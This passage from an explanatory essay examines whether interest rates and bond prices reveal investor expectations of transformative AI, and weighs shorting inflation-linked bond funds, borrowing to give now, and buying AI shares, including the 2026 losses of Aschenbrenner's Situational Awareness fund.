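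The obvious objection is that the shareholders should then borrow at close to zero and buy more shares, which would push the safe rate back up. The rate can stay low only if something stops them. They might fear a crash in AI shares, or be unable to borrow enough. An equity premium of more than 20% implies that these obstacles are very large, because investors would be forgoing an enormous expected profit. Obstacles that large are the least convincing part of the result, although they are not impossible during an upheaval in which nobody knows which companies will survive.

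Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations. If AI makes rich people richer and they save much of the gain, their savings could push yields down even while everyone expects to spend more. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But then the cost of insuring against an American default should fall when good AI news arrives, and they found no strong sign of that. None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. They suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On a separate Metaculus question, the chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly on average even around the releases that pushed back the date for general AI.

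The joint hypothesis problem applies here, because a test of the market is also a test of the economic model behind it. A 30-year real rate of about 3% fits the simple model if investors think transformative AI is unlikely for decades, but it may also fit Maresca's model if they expect it soon. The falls in yields around AI releases somewhat favour Maresca's model, and so does the contrast between open and closed AI models, if investors think closed ones concentrate the gains. But neither result is firm enough to show which economic model is right.

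The June 2026 version of the paper partly answers this challenge. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it shows that higher expected growth also raises real rates in some models where people can't insure themselves against every risk, as in Maresca's. So inequality and risk don't automatically prevent growth expectations from raising rates. Halperin said in March 2026 that growth above 10% would "certainly push up interest rates a lot", but Maresca's case of 11% growth is a direct counterexample, at least in theory.

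Maresca's argument is a much weaker objection to the other half of the original claim, which is about extinction. His result depends on some people gaining from AI while others fall behind, but extinction would leave no survivors to need their savings. A low 30-year real rate is therefore still evidence that investors don't expect AI to kill everyone soon, even if it is much weaker evidence about whether they expect AI to make some people very rich.

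## Bets: can people with short timelines profit from them?

Chow and colleagues suggested that readers who think bond prices are wrong about AI could bet on higher real interest rates, or borrow while rates are low and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research. The bet makes money only if other investors change their minds in time, while borrowing requires only a willing lender.

### Betting on higher interest rates

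An investor can bet against a bond by shorting it, which means borrowing it, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. One simple way to bet against long-term American inflation-linked bonds is to short LTPZ, an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade like a company's) that holds them. LTPZ suits the argument because its price depends mainly on real rates.

The possible gain depends on the fund's duration, which is roughly the percentage its price falls when yields rise by one percentage point. Chow and colleagues put LTPZ's duration at 20 years, so by their estimate a three-point rise would cut its price by 3 × 20 = 60%. This linear estimate is too high for such a large rise, because each further increase in yields cuts a percentage of an already lower price. The price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years would fall to e^(−0.03 × 20) ≈ 0.55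 of its old level, a loss of about 45%.

The post also mentions TTT, a fund that bets against ordinary long-term Treasuries with triple exposure. With a duration of 18, a three-point rise in yields would earn 3 × 18 × 3 = 162%, a return the authors called "mouth-watering". But TTT aims to triple each day's move, so its return over several years depends on the path prices take. If bonds rise by 10% and then fall back to where they started, the fund loses 30%, gains 27% and ends up down 11%. The Treasuries it bets against aren't linked to inflation, so a drop in expected inflation could cancel the gain from higher real rates.

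The estimated loss of about $2 trillion for the whole Treasury market assumes an average duration of about four years, so a rise of three percentage points in yields would cut the market's $17 trillion value by about 12%. Bonds with more than ten years to run accounted for about 55% of the market's sensitivity to rates. If only their yields rose, the loss would be $1.1 trillion, rounded down to $1 trillion. Traders could not collect the whole sum, because their selling would push the price down long before they had sold every long-term Treasury in private hands.

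### The cost of waiting

Early losses can force the investor out, as Chow and colleagues acknowledged, and waiting also costs money. A short seller pays a fee to borrow the shares and has to cover the fund's payouts in the meantime. PortfoliosLab puts LTPZ's payouts at $2.40 a share in 2025, or 4.64% of its price.

In the forum discussion of the post, one investor reported that a broker was charging between 4% and 6.44% a year to borrow LTPZ shares. The investor turned to Eurodollar futures, contracts whose value depends on short-term dollar interest rates at a chosen date. The investor spent nearly two months trying to sell a December 2032 contract at lower and lower prices, then gave up and sold September 2029 contracts instead. Large funds can bet more cheaply, but hardly anyone seems to have been trading on what short-term rates would be in the 2030s.

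The bet also fails if AI kills everyone before the bet pays off, though the authors thought this should deter only people who expect a very sudden takeover and are very sceptical of markets. A slower takeoff could spoil the bet too. Suppose transformative AI is ten years away, the last two years of its arrival are publicly visible, and bond investors push real rates up three points at the start of those two years. Suppose also that interest on the short seller's cash covers the fund's payouts. The short seller gains 45%, but eight years of borrowing fees at 4% a year take 32 points of that, leaving a 13% profit and two years to spend it. If investors reacted five years before the AI arrived, the profit would be 25%.

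Rates might jump by far more than three points if transformative AI were two years off. But a short position can't gain more than 100%, even if the bonds become worthless. Eight years of fees would reduce that gain to 68%, or about 6.7% a year, close to the 7% that Halperin gives as the historical return on shares. So a small investor needs several years of warning, or a very large fall in bond prices, for the bet to be clearly worthwhile. A large investor who pays no fee needs less warning or a smaller fall.

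An investor who expects a slow takeoff and attentive traders could also refuse the bet. If they find Caleb Maresca's model plausible, they have no reason to expect a profit from shorting bonds, however early the market notices.

### What the bet has earned since 2023

Real rates have risen since the post appeared, as the bet required. The 30-year rate rose from 1.6% to 2.75% by the end of March 2026, which implies a price fall of about 21% at a duration of 20.

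Owners of LTPZ lost much less than that. According to Total Real Returns (2026), which counts payouts as reinvested, the fund gained 0.96% in 2023, lost 4.80% in 2024 and gained 4.00% in 2025, for a three-year return of almost exactly zero. It then lost 6.63% in 2026 up to 19 November, which brings the loss since the start of 2023 to 6.7%.

The 21% figure leaves out the interest on the bonds and the increases in their value to match inflation. Consumer prices rose about 15% over the period, and figures from Total Real Returns show that LTPZ's owners lost about 19% after adjusting for this. The short seller, though, has to pay for those inflation increases, so made only about 7% in dollars before fees and interest.

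Interest could make a big difference. A short seller receives cash from selling the borrowed shares and can earn interest on it, although brokers often keep that interest when the customer is small. Short-term US interest rates were above 4% for most of the period. The table assumes that the cash earned 4% a year without compounding and that the borrowing fees reported on the forum stayed the same throughout.

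| Terms for someone who shorted LTPZ | Approximate result, January 2023 to 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 4% interest, no borrowing fee | +22% |
| 4% interest, 4% fee | +7% |
| 4% interest, 6.44% fee | −3% |
| No interest, 4% fee | −9% |

Even the best of these results is unimpressive, because shares would return about 30% over the same period at Halperin's figure of 7% a year after inflation. But the bet ties up relatively little money, so an investor could hold shares as well, and the bet would partly offset their losses if higher rates pushed share prices down.

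The bet was also volatile. By 19 October 2023, LTPZ had lost about 12% since the start of the year, putting the short seller well ahead. Over the next ten weeks, the fund rose about 15%, which wiped out that gain. Anyone who had shorted it in October with three times the exposure would have lost more than 40% of their money by the new year.

LTPZ fell by 32% in 2022, so the best year for this bet was the year before the post came out. Chow and colleagues noted that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds. How much such a position made would depend mostly on whether the investor opened it before or after the 2022 fall.

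A large profit would not have shown that the AI argument was right either, because monetary policy probably explains most of the rise in rates. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around major AI releases, so the short seller on average lost money around the news that was supposed to make the bet profitable.

### Borrowing to spend now

The paper's case for borrowing rests on the example of an interest-free $10 loan, which has an expected repayment of only $5 if there is a 50% chance of extinction next year.

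Borrowing can work even if the market never corrects. The borrower fixes the interest rate at the start, spends the money straight away, and benefits from the chance of never having to repay. A sudden AI takeover would ruin the short seller, but it doesn't weaken the case for borrowing. If other investors came to share the borrower's view, rates would rise and new loans would no longer be cheap.

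Chow and colleagues called the charitable version "impatient philanthropy", after the economist Phil Trammell's case for patient philanthropy. Trammell argues that donors who care about the future as much as the present should invest their money for a long time and give away a larger sum later. Donors with short timelines have the opposite incentive. A donor who sees a 5% chance of extinction every year could invest $100 at a real rate of 1.6% and have $117 in ten years, but would see only a 60% chance that anyone will be around to use it. The expected value is about $70, so giving the $100 now is better.

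But waiting looks better if the donor would otherwise own shares. At 7% a year, $100 grows to $197 in ten years, which is worth about $118 after allowing for the risk of extinction. Giving now would still be better if money for AI safety does much more good today than it will then. That may well be true, because research takes time and may come too late to use if it is funded later.

Few people can borrow on the terms in the example. Lenders want income or collateral, and a charity that plans to spend the whole loan on research can offer little of either. Homeowners come closest to getting such terms. One participant in the forum discussions said investors who expected transformative AI soon were drawn to cheap 30-year mortgages.

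The worst outcome for the borrower is a future with neither extinction nor explosive growth. A charity that borrows $1 million for ten years at 5% above inflation will owe about $1.6 million in today's money, and its supporters may have lost interest by then because its forecast was wrong. Donors with savings can avoid this danger by giving sooner instead of borrowing. The authors asked philanthropists to plan with a discount rate that reflects their timelines, but said they were not calling for a radical rethink.

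### Buying AI shares instead

Most investors with short timelines have preferred AI shares to bets on bonds. But Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in an appendix to their post that share prices are a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive. Share prices don't reflect the risk of extinction, and they can mislead even if all goes well, because AI companies may not keep the profits. The companies might have promised to limit their profits, or a government might take them over. The company that builds transformative AI may also not be publicly traded.

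Their last reason concerns interest rates. News that transformative AI was close could raise rates enough to lower share prices, even if it also raised profits. In the simplest formula, a share price is P = D/r, where D is the yearly profit paid to shareholders and r is the rate investors use to discount it. If a company pays $5 a year and the rate is 5%, the share is worth $100. If AI doubles the payment to $10 but triples the rate to 15%, the share falls to $67.

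One critic answered that investors should compare chipmakers with the rest of the stock market. Higher interest rates affect all shares, so the comparison removes much of their effect, and most big chipmakers are public companies. This is a good reply to the last two objections. But the comparison still can't capture the risk of extinction, and it mainly measures how much investors expect AI companies to spend on chips. The critic also pointed out that Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% in under a year, almost exactly the return the authors had said investors could earn from a three-point rise in rates.

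That was an excellent return, but it didn't test the claim about bonds. Chip sales can soar without the economy growing by 30% a year. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that AI companies could plausibly make a lot of money in a boom like the late 1990s, with transformative AI still decades away. Mazlish and his co-authors accept that shares may be a good way to profit from short timelines, even though they think share prices are useless for forecasting timelines.

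A commenter on the appendix gave a separate reason for AI safety donors to buy AI shares. These donors need money most if AI arrives quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well. They might therefore want to own the shares even at a fair price, and accept being poorer if AI turns out to matter less.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, shows that the bet on shares can bring both large gains and large losses. The financial writer Kim (2026) reported that the fund was up 439% at the end of June 2026. The Reuters journalists Sen and Saini saw a letter to investors saying that the portfolio lost 67% of its value in July. The fund had borrowed heavily to buy AI shares, and when their prices fell, its banks demanded more cash. The fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm.

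Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports that the fund gained 88.5% after fees from January through September. So $100 invested at the start of January would have grown to about $539 by the end of June, then fallen to about $189 by the end of September. An investor who joined at the end of June would have had $35 left of every $100.

The bet on AI shares and the bet against bonds gave opposite results that summer. On 4 August, days after the fund's near-collapse, the 30-year real rate was 2.96%, above its March average. Someone who had shorted long-term inflation-linked bonds in March would have been ahead on price, while the best-known investor with short timelines was selling his portfolio to stay in business.

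Aschenbrenner's fund returned to the market within about a week with a new $400 million bet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. It had rebuilt a large holding of AI shares and options before prices fell in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. The 88.5% gain doesn't include whatever the fund lost then. By 19 November, Aschenbrenner was exploring a relaunch that would again use borrowed money, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.
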